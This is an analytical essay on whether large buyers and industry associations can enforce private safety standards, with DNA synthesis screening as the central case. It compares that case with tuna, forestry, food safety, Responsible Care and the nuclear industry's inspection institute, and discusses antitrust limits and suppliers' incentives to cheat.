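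The worldwide record fits a critical mass better than complete success. Americans ate about half of the world's canned tuna, so the three canners controlled roughly 42 percent of world demand. The other 58 percent was enough to keep many boats in business. Fleets from nine other countries still set their nets around dolphins, and in 2018 they caught about 61 percent of the yellowfin that net-fishing boats took in the eastern Pacific. The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, the region's treaty body, recorded 9,449 such catches in 2025 by mid-October (IATTC, 2025).

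Those boats kill far fewer dolphins than they used to. IATTC figures for five recent years average 813 deaths a year, from more than 10,000 catches. Much of the early fall came from better nets and a manoeuvre that lets dolphins escape, both invented by fishing captains. Later improvement owes a lot to a 1992 agreement among the fishing nations that limited dolphin deaths for each boat. An independent observer now sails on every large boat, and a boat that reaches its limit has to stop netting dolphins for the year. According to Ballance and colleagues, the fishing nations accepted these rules because they wanted to get back into the American market. So the canners and the American government influenced even suppliers that never met the private standard, but those suppliers became more careful because of a treaty.

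### Lumber

After diplomatic efforts to protect tropical rainforests collapsed in 1992, the World Wildlife Fund organised a private body, the Forest Stewardship Council, to write rules for logging. Activists shamed large retailers into demanding certified wood. This worked well in home improvement, a business with a few very large chains. Home Depot announced in 1999 that it intended to move its whole stock to suppliers that met standards only the council's rules then satisfied, and other chains soon followed. By 2002 buyers with about a quarter of the American market had said they preferred wood certified by the council.

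A quarter of the market was far too little to impose the standard. Maurer reports that these buyers focused overwhelmingly on large suppliers such as Weyerhaeuser. The many home builders, who compete hard on price, kept buying from small landowners at the lowest price they could find. A landowner with few trees needs few customers, so the critical mass in lumber must be close to 100 percent. Producers that disliked the council's rules also set up their own certification scheme.

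By 2012, forestry standards covered roughly 10 percent of the world's forests, even though complying could cost up to 10 percent of revenue. When a certified forest produces less, loggers elsewhere usually make up the difference. Maurer still considers the standards a gain, unless the replacement land is more vulnerable than the land they protect. A standard against weapons would fail if other suppliers made up the difference in the same way.

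### Where the buyers' power runs out

Falling just short of the critical mass is therefore much more dangerous when the goods can help make a weapon. If buyers with 84 percent of demand insist on the strict standard in a market where they need 85 percent, one lax supplier stays in business, which is enough for an attacker.

Even buyers who reach the critical mass may have to wait for the standard to take hold. Proposition 7 describes the market after unprofitable suppliers have left, which can take years. Investors often fund a start-up through a long period of losses, and a hostile government could subsidise a supplier indefinitely. With such funding, a lax supplier could stay in business even though the refusers' 12 units are too few to cover its costs.

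Cheaper equipment weakens the buyers further. If a supplier's fixed costs fell from $15 million a year to $1 million, it could survive on one unit, and buyers would need to account for 99 percent of demand to impose their standard. Suppliers' size relative to the market can change within a few years, so a standard that held when production needed a factory may fail once it needs only a small laboratory. The standard also doesn't bind suppliers outside the reach of Western customers.

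The buyers also have to act together. StarKist's rivals copied it at once because shoppers could see which cans had the promise on them, and a canner that refused to make it risked losing sales. Shoppers can't see whether a drug began with DNA from a careful supplier, so a drug company with 10 percent of demand gains little by acting alone. If others with 60 percent have already insisted on strict screening, its support brings the total to 70, and a lax supplier survives anyway. If the others have 78 percent, the lax supplier survives only if the company doesn't join them. Each company may prefer to wait until it is sure its support will be decisive, or hope that the others will succeed without it. They could agree to move together, but the ruling against the dress manufacturers' guild makes lawyers nervous about such an agreement.

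Some buyers may have too little at stake to want strict rules. Universities that order DNA for basic research don't have a product to lose, as a drug company does, and a company that could easily return to older methods would lose little in a shutdown. Proposition 6 implies that both would favour weak rules. Engelhardt and Maurer add that buyers in very technical fields often don't know which precautions work, and may leave the content of the standard entirely to their suppliers.

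Small DNA suppliers led the push for strict rules, while large ones favoured weaker rules. AstraZeneca, one of the industry's biggest customers, wanted its suppliers to regulate themselves but carefully avoided saying how thorough their checks should be.

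## How rival standards compete and who gains from a weak one

A drug company that lets its suppliers decide what a screening standard contains has to choose among their proposals. The suppliers know what each check costs and have reasons not to tell the company. European supermarkets had the same problem when they began writing food safety rules in the 1990s. They knew little about which measures were practical, and suppliers hesitated to tell them because the supermarkets could use the information to demand further concessions. Engelhardt and Maurer suggest that buyers can learn something from which suppliers back which rule.

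### Why an established supplier might want a weak rule

In Proposition 5, Engelhardt and Maurer drop the assumption that buyers know their suppliers' costs. They argue that established suppliers may propose a weak rule to keep newcomers out. A strict rule would make room for more suppliers because it makes a disaster less likely, which lowers the damages each supplier expects to pay. Those expected damages are a fixed cost, so lowering them lets each supplier break even on fewer orders.

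In the earlier invented market, buyers order 100 batches of DNA a year, and each supplier earns $1 million per batch and has $15 million a year in ordinary fixed costs. If suppliers must pay for all the harm from a $1 trillion disaster, and a weak rule leaves a 6 in 100,000 chance of one each year, the industry expects to pay $60 million a year. Two suppliers can split that and still make $5 million each, but if a third joined them, all three would lose money.

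A strict rule cuts the chance to 2 in 100,000 and the bill to $20 million. If the checks cost the same for every order and customers pay for them, the market has room for five suppliers, each earning only $1 million. The two established firms would earn $25 million each under the strict rule if no other firms entered, but they propose the weak rule because others would enter.

Engelhardt and Maurer support the proposition with a graph of one established firm and one newcomer, but left its formal proof "to be added". By their formulas, tightening *r* from 1 to 3 cuts a supplier's break-even volume by 59 percent. Lower expected damages alone would cut it by 29 percent. The rest comes from an assumption that each additional order costs more to fill than the last, and that strict checks make this increase steeper. Since the price equals the cost of the last order, the supplier earns more on all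 the earlier ones. It isn't obvious why DNA screening would affect costs this way.

### The opposite result in the abstracts

Engelhardt and Maurer write in the abstract of the same paper that established firms may deter entry by proposing a *high* standard. The same wording appears in the programme of the Los Angeles conference, and they repeat the claim in the abstract of the second version. They don't explain the reversal in either abstract.

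Either result can be right, depending on which costs grow with sales. In the main text of the first version, liability is the only fixed cost, and the cost of the checks depends on the number of orders. Suppose instead that suppliers never pay for a disaster, and that the strict rule makes each one spend $15 million a year on staff, software and a database, however few orders it fills. The market then has room for six suppliers under the weak rule but only three under the strict one, each earning twice as much.

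| What suppliers pay after a disaster | Cost of strict checks | Rule | Suppliers the market can support | Yearly profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm | Per order, paid by customers | Weak | 2 | $5 million |
| All the harm | Per order, paid by customers | Strict | 5 | $1 million |
| Nothing | $15 million a year per supplier | Weak | 6 | $1.7 million |
| Nothing | $15 million a year per supplier | Strict | 3 | $3.3 million |

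A strict rule helps newcomers only if it reduces each supplier's expected damages by more than it raises the supplier's fixed costs. Judgement-proof suppliers expect to pay hardly any damages, so a strict rule can't reduce them by much. If suppliers expect to pay 1 percent of the harm, the industry's bill in the first example falls from $600,000 to $200,000, and the market has room for six suppliers under either rule. Weak rules therefore protect incumbents in this way only at a level of liability that dual-use suppliers rarely face.

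The food industry offers some support for the version in the abstracts. Maurer reports that supermarkets' private standards were so burdensome that they drove many small farmers out of the market. For DNA, Diggans and Leproust (2019), in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, describe the cost of screening as relatively fixed while the price of DNA falls. That could mean a fixed cost per order, which cuts into the profit on cheap orders for large and small suppliers alike. A small supplier is at a disadvantage only if the cost is the same however many orders it fills, as with software or the salary of a biologist with few orders to check.

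Engelhardt and Maurer advise buyers to favour the strictest standard on offer. They reason that a newcomer would back a strict rule only if it could make a profit under it, so a newcomer's support shows that the rule is affordable. But if strict checks are mainly a fixed cost, established firms may back them to shut others out. The advice can also fail under the model's own assumptions. Customers pay for the checks through the price, so a newcomer that gains from lower liability may favour a rule much stricter than the one that would make DNA cheapest.

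### The DNA standards dispute

Engelhardt and Maurer take the split between large and small DNA suppliers as real-world support for Proposition 5. The dispute grew out of an embarrassment in June 2006, when a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a 78-letter piece of the 185,000-letter smallpox genome for delivery to a house in London. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, think suppliers probably took the story as a warning of what a real attack would do to the whole industry. That summer seven suppliers, including Geneart in Germany and Blue Heron Biotechnology in Washington State, formed a consortium to harmonise their screening. It relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

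Five German firms outside that consortium set up the International Association Synthetic Biology in April 2007. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, gives the fullest account of what followed in *Double-Edged DNA*, written for Issues in Science and Technology a few months after the dispute. At a workshop in Munich in 2008, the members agreed not to compete on biosecurity and to share the work of building a screening system. By the middle of that year they had circulated a draft code under which software would compare every order with GenBank, a public database of known DNA sequences, and a human expert would judge the closest match. If the match was dangerous, the supplier would investigate the customer before making the DNA.

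Maurer reports that a biologist with a doctorate might spend up to two hours reviewing an order, which he calls a significant burden when the average order was worth only $10,000. The burden was probably smaller, because two hours at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $200, or 2 percent of an average order, and Tucker estimates that pathogen sequences make up only about 1 percent of the market. But software also flags harmless genes that dangerous and ordinary microbes share, and somebody has to review those too. Prices were also falling, and the same two hours would cost 20 percent of a $1,000 order.

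In the summer of 2009 the two largest suppliers, Geneart and DNA2.0 of California, proposed to drop the human expert and rely on software to compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences, which the firms would keep up to date. This would be faster and cheaper, but it would miss anything that wasn't on the list. Maurer later attributed the plan to an American trade association, although accounts from the time name these two companies, and Geneart was German. *Nature* called the result a "standards war". In a *Nature* article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Maurer, who was helping the German association with its code, called it "a race to the bottom" because one company with a lower standard could lead the others to lower theirs.

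The sponsors of the automated plan withdrew it in September after critics pointed out that it was weaker than the screening many firms already did. Geneart itself seems to have proposed a rule for the industry that was weaker than its own practice. Lok reported in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that both Geneart and Blue Heron described their existing practice as not much different from the German code.

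The German association finished its code at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Maurer dates the meeting to October 2009, but Lok's report and Epstein and colleagues place it on 3 November. Geneart attended, but DNA2.0 did not. The participants argued over whether suppliers should try to work out what each ordered gene does, and left the decision to each company. The final text required a molecular biologist or similar expert to assess every match the software found.

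AstraZeneca also attended, and as one of the industry's biggest customers it could have settled the matter by choosing a standard. By Maurer's account, it avoided endorsing any particular level of effort, so suppliers had to do something but could decide nearly everything else themselves. Other sources describe a more active role. Progress Educational Trust's *first synthetic biology code of conduct launched* lists AstraZeneca as a supporter of the German code, and Tucker wrote in 2010 that the company already required its DNA suppliers to comply with "the screening guidelines", without saying which ones. These accounts are compatible if AstraZeneca insisted on screening but would have accepted either standard. They fit less well with Engelhardt and Maurer's claim that drug companies sensibly picked the stricter proposal.

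The association's five members adopted the code, as did a few outsiders, including a Chinese supplier. Geneart and Blue Heron declined. According to Tucker, they objected that the code left key technical decisions to an expert group that didn't answer to the participating companies. Meanwhile, Geneart and DNA2.0 had been meeting secretly with other large suppliers. On 19 November, Geneart, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, with its own protocol. In ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the founders put their combined share at about 80 percent of the world's capacity.

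The new protocol also required a human expert to review suspicious matches, and Tucker found it "remarkably similar" to the German code. Blue Heron's chief scientist had predicted this at the Cambridge meeting, telling Lok that firms might sign different documents but "it's going to come to the same thing".

Human review prevailed although its original sponsors supplied less than a fifth of the market. Buyers' power explains only part of this, since the one large buyer on record didn't insist on human review. A more likely reason is that the big firms already employed reviewers, so matching the German code cost them little. A weaker code had also brought them criticism in a leading journal just as American officials were drafting guidelines. Tucker adds that screening cost little compared with a supplier's other expenses, so skipping it wouldn't have given any firm much of a price advantage.

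The large firms kept control of later changes to the consortium's protocol. The German association had let any firm help draft its code, but only consortium members could revise the protocol, and smaller suppliers worried at the time that the consortium would ignore their interests. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026), the consortium now has 36 members with about 80 percent of the world market, and only companies that earn more than $5 million a year from gene synthesis can vote. Other firms may follow the protocol but cannot vote on how strict it will be.

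### What competition between standards reveals

Maurer thinks contests between standards are a good way to find out what precautions cost. DNA suppliers often argued about whether they could afford human review. A public hearing could hardly have settled this, because only the suppliers had seen their accounts. Once some firms were paying reviewers and staying in business, outsiders could see that human review was affordable. Rival bodies also have to attract members, so they tend to copy each other's improvements.

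This evidence shows only that the firms that chose a precaution could afford it, and those firms may be unusual. Engelhardt and Maurer write that idealistic executives drove the DNA initiative, and such executives may accept lower profits than their competitors would. Competition also can't show whether a precaution works. By 2010 Blue Heron's screening had flagged many orders for pathogen genes, but its reviewers had never found a customer with malicious intent. This may be because screening deterred attackers or because there were none.

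Rival standards can also coexist for years, as they have in food. European supermarkets wrote their first strict safety rules after the mad cow disease scandals of the mid-1990s. Because each supermarket had different rules, suppliers had to run duplicate facilities and fewer could compete for any one order, which raised the supermarkets' own costs. British retailers agreed on a common standard in 1996, German and French retailers on another in 2002, and American retailers on a third in 2003. The next year thirteen large retailers tried to replace all three with a single standard called Global Gap, but the older standards survived alongside it. The retailers' approval scheme, the Global Food Safety Initiative, accepted all four.

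When retailers accept several standards, a supplier can choose the easiest, and Engelhardt and Maurer presume that only the lowest is binding. But Maurer later reports that in the food industry, improvements in one standard often spread to the others. Retailers set targets several years ahead, and suppliers that upgraded early were more likely to win contracts. Two of the standards bodies also gave suppliers about as much power as retailers, so suppliers could block unreasonable demands. A supermarket has its own reason to care which standard a supplier follows, because the food may make its customers ill.

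Timber buyers have less at stake, and the looser forestry standard has done better. The scheme that producers set up to compete with the Forest Stewardship Council covers about twice as much forest, although the two sets of rules have become more similar. Engelhardt and Maurer cite the writer Michael Conroy, who argues that the forestry, fishing, clothing and coffee industries all wrote their own standards to keep stronger, activist-backed ones from becoming dominant.

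When a technology could be used for weapons, the weaker of two accepted standards sets the level of protection, because an attacker can order from a company that follows it. The similarity of the two DNA protocols therefore mattered more than a victory for either association would have. But Tucker reported fears that the industry would settle on the weakest standard, because the US government issued weaker draft guidelines that same November.

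### When an agreement on standards breaks antitrust law

Buyers could remove the weak standard by agreeing to accept only the strict one, but antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Officials and courts have some reason to be suspicious of such agreements. Engelhardt and Maurer describe a 1999 model by Devon Garvie in which electricity companies that adopt a common pollution standard also produce less and collect more revenue, at their customers' expense.

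American law is fairly lenient toward firms that only write a standard. Rule (1989), then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in *Antitrust Laws and Trade & Professional Associations* that industries may legitimately do a great deal to regulate themselves. Valentine (1998), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Antitrust Enforcement*, describes how the government's attitude to industry cooperation shifted from "visceral opposition" around 1900 to a growing acceptance of its benefits. Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach lawyers call the rule of reason. They treat group boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with another firm, much more severely.

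*The Antitrust Constitution* (Nachbar, 2013) describes a boycott organised by a guild of dress manufacturers. Its members wanted to stop rivals from copying designs they had spent time and money on, so they enlisted retailers to refuse to deal with the copyists. The Supreme Court would not consider whether the boycott was reasonable, and added that the boycott would be unlawful even if every state treated copying as a legal wrong.

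A safety standard can lead to the same kind of lawsuit. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that the American Gas Association had unfairly refused to give a gas burner its seal of approval, and that gas companies would not supply gas for burners without it. The Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead. The German DNA association also planned a seal of approval, and Tucker suggested that scientific societies and major customers could refuse to buy from companies that don't screen. If they agreed to do this, a supplier without the seal could make a similar complaint.

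The buyers could not defend themselves simply by saying that lives were at stake. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had justified on the ground that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court has since narrowed its automatic condemnation of boycotts, mainly to those by firms that have market power or control something their competitors need. This doesn't help the buyers much, because they can impose a standard on a whole industry only if they account for most of the demand. The more fully a private standard substitutes for regulation, the more it resembles the boycotts that courts condemn automatically.

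European rules create a similar difficulty. The European Commission's guidelines on agreements between competitors treat a standard as normally harmless if anyone may help to write it, the procedure is open, firms can get access to it on fair terms, and compliance is voluntary, but a voluntary standard cannot replace regulation.

Firms can also face antitrust claims over how they write a standard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that they were not immune from antitrust liability, explaining that courts tolerate private standards on the understanding that fair procedures keep firms with a commercial interest from biasing the result. On that reasoning, the open German process looks legally safer than a protocol that five large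 suppliers wrote in private, though no court seems to have considered either.

Antitrust law lets each buyer act alone. AstraZeneca can drop any supplier that doesn't screen, and other drug companies can copy it, as StarKist's rivals did with tuna. But they can't safely promise one another in advance to move together, which is the assurance a hesitant buyer would want.

Worries about the law also make suppliers reluctant to tell one another which customers they have refused, although Tucker thinks a wish to protect trade secrets plays a part. In the earlier example, an attacker who could try ten careful suppliers in turn had about a 40 percent chance of success, which would fall to 5 percent if the first refusal alerted the other nine. Tucker considers such sharing feasible because pathogen sequences make up so little of the market that the information has little commercial value. Suppliers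 would still be legally safer if each decided for itself what to do with a warning, since an agreement to turn the customer away would be another boycott.

Maurer wants courts to accept standards that set a neutral goal and let each firm decide how to meet it. He wants courts to remain suspicious of standards that favour particular firms or technologies, or that impose fees that raise prices. A rule requiring every supplier to catch a given proportion of test orders would probably qualify. The rule that both DNA groups adopted might not, because it specifies human review and so favours firms that already employ reviewers.

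## Whether suppliers obey

A gene supplier can sign a screening protocol, advertise that it has signed, and then ship suspicious orders without investigating them. Its honest customers would probably never find out, because their own orders would arrive as usual. Large buyers might therefore impose a standard on every supplier and still get very little screening.

### The temptation to cheat

In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, the economist Shapiro (1983) analysed markets in which buyers can't judge quality before they pay. A firm with a good reputation can lower its quality, keep charging the old price, and leave the market when customers notice. Shapiro concluded that a firm will maintain its quality only if good products sell at a lasting premium over their cost, and the premium is worth more to the firm than the quick profit from cheating.

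An earlier version, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), derives the size of the premium. Let *c* be the cost of the good product, *c₀* the cost of the worst version the firm could sell, and *i* the interest rate. If customers notice the drop in quality after one period, the price must be at least

c + i × (c – c₀)

A firm that cheats saves c – c₀ once and then loses the premium in every later period. The sooner customers notice, the smaller the premium needed to deter cheating, and if they noticed at once, no premium would be needed.

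Suppose that reviewing suspicious orders adds $2 to the average cost of a $100 DNA order, and that the interest rate is 10 percent a year. The premium needed to keep the supplier reviewing orders depends on how customers would learn that it had stopped.

| How customers find out | Premium needed per order |
|---|---|
| For certain, after one year | $0.20 |
| 50 percent chance each year | $0.40 |
| For certain, after ten years | $3.19 |
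| 1 percent chance each year | $20 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance each year | $200 |

Customers usually find out that a product is bad by using it, but a drug company can use a supplier's DNA for years without learning whether the supplier follows the standard when it sells to others. If only an attack would reveal a violation, the chance of discovery might be 1 in 1,000 a year or less, and no customer would pay a $200 premium on a $100 order.

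A legal minimum makes it easier to keep firms honest. It raises *c₀*, so a firm that cheats on the private standard but still obeys the law saves less.

### Auditors and large buyers

An outside auditor could raise the chance of discovery, but the auditor faces a similar temptation. Maurer cites work by Scarpa showing that an auditor can usually make a one-time profit by quietly cutting inspections while still collecting fees. The firms that pay those fees are often the ones being inspected, so they may not object. Tuna companies, for instance, pay Earth Island Institute to inspect canneries, docks and boats. As a campaign group, however, the institute has its own reasons to inspect thoroughly, which a commercial auditor may lack.

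Maurer accepts that cheating is a deep problem for older kinds of self-governance, but argues that anchor firms can largely overcome it because they earn nothing when their suppliers cheat and can lose a lot of market share if the cheating is exposed. He adds that they can enforce standards through the supply chains they already use to police price and quality. His evidence, which he calls anecdotal, is that executives disagree about how much to spend on enforcement but agree that cheating is dangerous, and sometimes drop a supplier over it.

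The arithmetic can support his argument. In the earlier invented market, one supplier sold 20 batches of DNA and made $5 million a year. Suppose it would lose all of that if its anchor firm caught it cheating, and that skipping the checks would save it $1 million a year. At 10 percent interest, a 2 percent chance each year of being caught would be enough to keep it honest. The steady profit on a large customer's orders gives the supplier a reason to comply, as Shapiro's premium does.

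If competition has cut the supplier's profit to $500,000, though, the chance of discovery has to be 20 percent. So the thin margins that give anchor firms their power also leave a supplier with little profit to lose by cheating. Its fixed investments partly make up for this, because a supplier that has to close also loses the capital it can't use elsewhere. Shapiro remarks that such capital could partly substitute for a reputation.

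The anchor firm also needs an incentive to check its suppliers. Suppose a drug company would lose $10 billion in a shutdown, and a cheating supplier raises the yearly chance of one by 1 in 10,000. That supplier adds $1 million a year to the company's expected losses, enough to pay for many test orders. But every other drug company benefits from the tests too, so each may leave them to others. There is little public evidence that any of them runs such tests.

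### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no outside check and no real penalty. Its ten principles and six codes contained more than 100 management practices, which specified activities to carry out, but each company set its own targets. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the trade association a report signed by their chief executive. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had expelled nobody for ignoring the codes.

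In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members' plants with non-members' plants, using data on 3,606 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. Members were about a tenth of the 1,500 or so firms, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox added up each plant's reported emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and scored the plant against others of its size in the same line of business.

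In the study, members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis used only changes within each firm, such as joining or leaving, so the study is only tentative evidence that membership made firms worse. It is stronger evidence that membership did not make them better. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and non-members improved faster after the programme began, while members did not. Firms that were dirty for their line of business were also more likely to join, perhaps some to get help and others to deflect criticism.

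This self-selection makes the comparison hard to interpret, because a firm that struggles to cut pollution might do badly with or without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by studying companies with several plants. For example, if regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. The economists used this kind of outside pressure to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining, and compared members' plants with statistically similar plants owned by non-members.

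In the version they published in 2013, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of lost progress. The method could mislead if Dow responded to the pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana. But neither study gives any sign that members cut pollution because they had promised to.

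Accidents may be different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used similar methods on 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented about 3 serious accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. Matching members' plants with similar non-members' plants instead gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

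The smaller estimate is easier to believe. According to slides by the same economists, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year and non-members had 1.12. The larger estimate implies that members would have had 4.3 without the programme, nearly four times the non-members' rate. It is also statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. The smaller estimate would still mean that the programme prevented about 30 percent of members' accidents.

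Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to who benefits. An accident hurts the company's own workers and raises its insurance costs, and managers can prevent many accidents by focusing more on safety. Responsible Care got them to do so, partly because chief executives from leading firms pressed the laggards at quarterly meetings. Cutting pollution takes expensive equipment, and much of the pollution was legal anyway. If this explanation is right, suppliers are likely to comply poorly with DNA screening standards, because screening costs them money on every suspicious order and mostly protects strangers.

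King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programmes tend to use outside parties to check compliance and have some outside power behind them, such as activists or the threat of regulation. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants, though serious accidents are so rare that a modest effect could have gone undetected.

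The result may have been disappointing because a certifier can only check what the standard demands. If the codes still let each company choose its own targets, a company could pass without emitting any less. Scarpa's point about auditors may also help explain the result, but these studies can't separate the two explanations.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Firms seem to obey private standards much better in nuclear power. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and follows its practices. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, the institute was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years when a government commission studied it after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill.

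Jeff Place, an executive at the institute, says in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier 2026) that it employs 300 people and borrows about 60 more from the industry. The borrowed staff have a reason to inspect carefully that a hired auditor lacks, because an accident at the plant they are inspecting could close their own. When inspectors find a serious shortcoming, they document it and its causes, and the institute works with the plant until the plant has fixed it. Between visits, the institute monitors each plant's data and decides how much attention the plant needs.

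The pressure on a weak plant comes mainly from the chief executives of other utilities. They sit on the institute's board and have to attend a meeting on the inspection results, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The chairman of American Electric Power said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors but knew less about two of its coal units. The inspection reports are confidential, which probably makes plant managers franker but means the public has to take the inspections on trust.

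According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged the institute in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority. According to the same presentation, a plant's rating affects the cost of its insurance, and pressure from the institute can lead to a shutdown.

This system has strong outside support. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant, and King and Lenox note that the institute has twice given the commission its own assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They quote Rees, who calls the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The law also requires utilities to train their operators properly, and the commission relies on the institute's accreditation as evidence that they do. Five-person panels, each with three members from outside the utilities,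 renew the accreditation every six years.

Insurance also encourages plants to comply, because owners share the cost of a large accident and a plant that left the institute would lose its cover from the industry's mutual insurer.

The market makes compliance easier too. King and Lenox point out that there were few nuclear utilities and that regulation limited competition among them, so a careful company didn't lose sales to a careless one. Good operation also pays for itself. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

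Nobody can say how much of the improvement in nuclear safety came from the institute. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in concentrated industries almost every firm usually adopts a programme at the same time, leaving no outsiders for comparison. Camacho mentions a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked the institute's work to fewer unplanned shutdowns, but the study relied on a model. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's own trade association, credits a strong independent regulator as well as the institute.

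The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill recommended that drilling companies set up something similar. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), it concluded that the offshore industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, and that oversight alone would not be enough.

New companies are testing how voluntary membership is. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined the institute's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the commission would oversee small commercial reactors. These start-ups have no plants to lose if an accident turns the public against nuclear power. Insurers may push them to join once they have a reactor to insure.

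### What the DNA consortium can require

DNA suppliers have almost none of these supports. The protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of large suppliers, requires a member that finds a suspicious sequence to look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. According to van der Kley, the consortium also tracks orders for known pathogens across suppliers. Van der Kley wants governments to take over this tracking and extend it to all gene orders.

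Van der Kley describes the consortium's guidelines as non-binding. The consortium could probably do no more than expel a member that stopped screening, and there seems to be no public record of an expulsion. An expelled firm could go on selling DNA, and would suffer only if its customers cared about the expulsion, which the consortium can't make them do.

The latest estimate of the consortium's share of the world market is about 80 percent, the same figure that its five founders gave for their share of capacity in 2009. The share could have stayed the same while membership grew sevenfold, but it seems more likely that nobody has measured it carefully. Many suppliers are private companies that don't publish their sales, so the figure probably comes from the industry's own estimates.

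The remaining 20 percent of the market could include dozens of small firms, and weakest-link risk depends on them. Some of them may screen without belonging to the consortium. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on DNA security, aims for more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). That suggests a smaller share of companies does so now.

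Jason Gammack runs Ansa Biotechnologies, a DNA supplier that screens its orders. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (2026), he calls the present system useful but "largely an honor system." Companies have agreed on how to behave and asked one another to comply, he writes, but a supplier that skips the screening may win the order. He wants the law to require screening, with audits and penalties. His company already pays for screening, so he would benefit from a rule that made his competitors pay too. But Shapiro's theory would also predict this complaint from an honest firm whose customers pay no premium for honesty.

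### Costly checks on cheap orders

The temptation to skip manual checks has grown as DNA has become cheaper. Van der Kley writes that some gene fragments that ought to get a manual check sell for less than $100, and that pressure to lower prices has squeezed suppliers' margins for years. If a two-hour review costs $200, it would have been a small part of the price of an average order in 2009, but it is twice the price of a $100 order.

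If one order in a hundred needs a $200 review, the cost averages only $2 an order, as in the first example, and a supplier could add that to everybody's price. But the whole $200 falls on a single order that can't repay it, and an employee under pressure can avoid the expense by refusing the order or approving it after a glance. Wrongly refusing an order is safer than wrongly approving one, but the customer is nearly always an honest researcher, who may take all future orders elsewhere. Automated screening is the obvious way to save the money, but Van der Kley expects it to make both kinds of mistake.

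A nuclear utility that follows the institute's advice may save $10 million by avoiding one shutdown, while a DNA supplier that reviews an order carefully normally gains only the sale.

### What tests of screening have found

Outside tests of DNA screening have had mixed results at best. In 2023 a team obtained material from commercial suppliers that effective screening should have stopped. In October 2025 another group found that screening software missed some potentially dangerous sequences, and developers then released a patch that fixed that weakness. Monrad and colleagues warned in November 2026 that advances in AI may make many current protocols inadequate without further changes.

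Failing such a test doesn't prove that a supplier cheated. A company can follow the protocol exactly and still miss a dangerous order because the protocol or the software is out of date. The 2025 result looks like this kind of failure, since a patch could fix it. An attacker can exploit either kind, but the cause matters to a buyer. Threatening to leave can make a supplier do the checks it promised, but it can't make those checks work if nobody has invented better ones.

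A test can also measure the wrong thing. The oil spill commission recounts that BP reported cutting injuries and spills by about 75 percent after 1999, yet an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. Investigators found that managers had tracked everyday injuries to workers and neglected the hazards that cause explosions. Testers of DNA suppliers could make a similar mistake if they concentrated on the software and neglected the staff who question customers.

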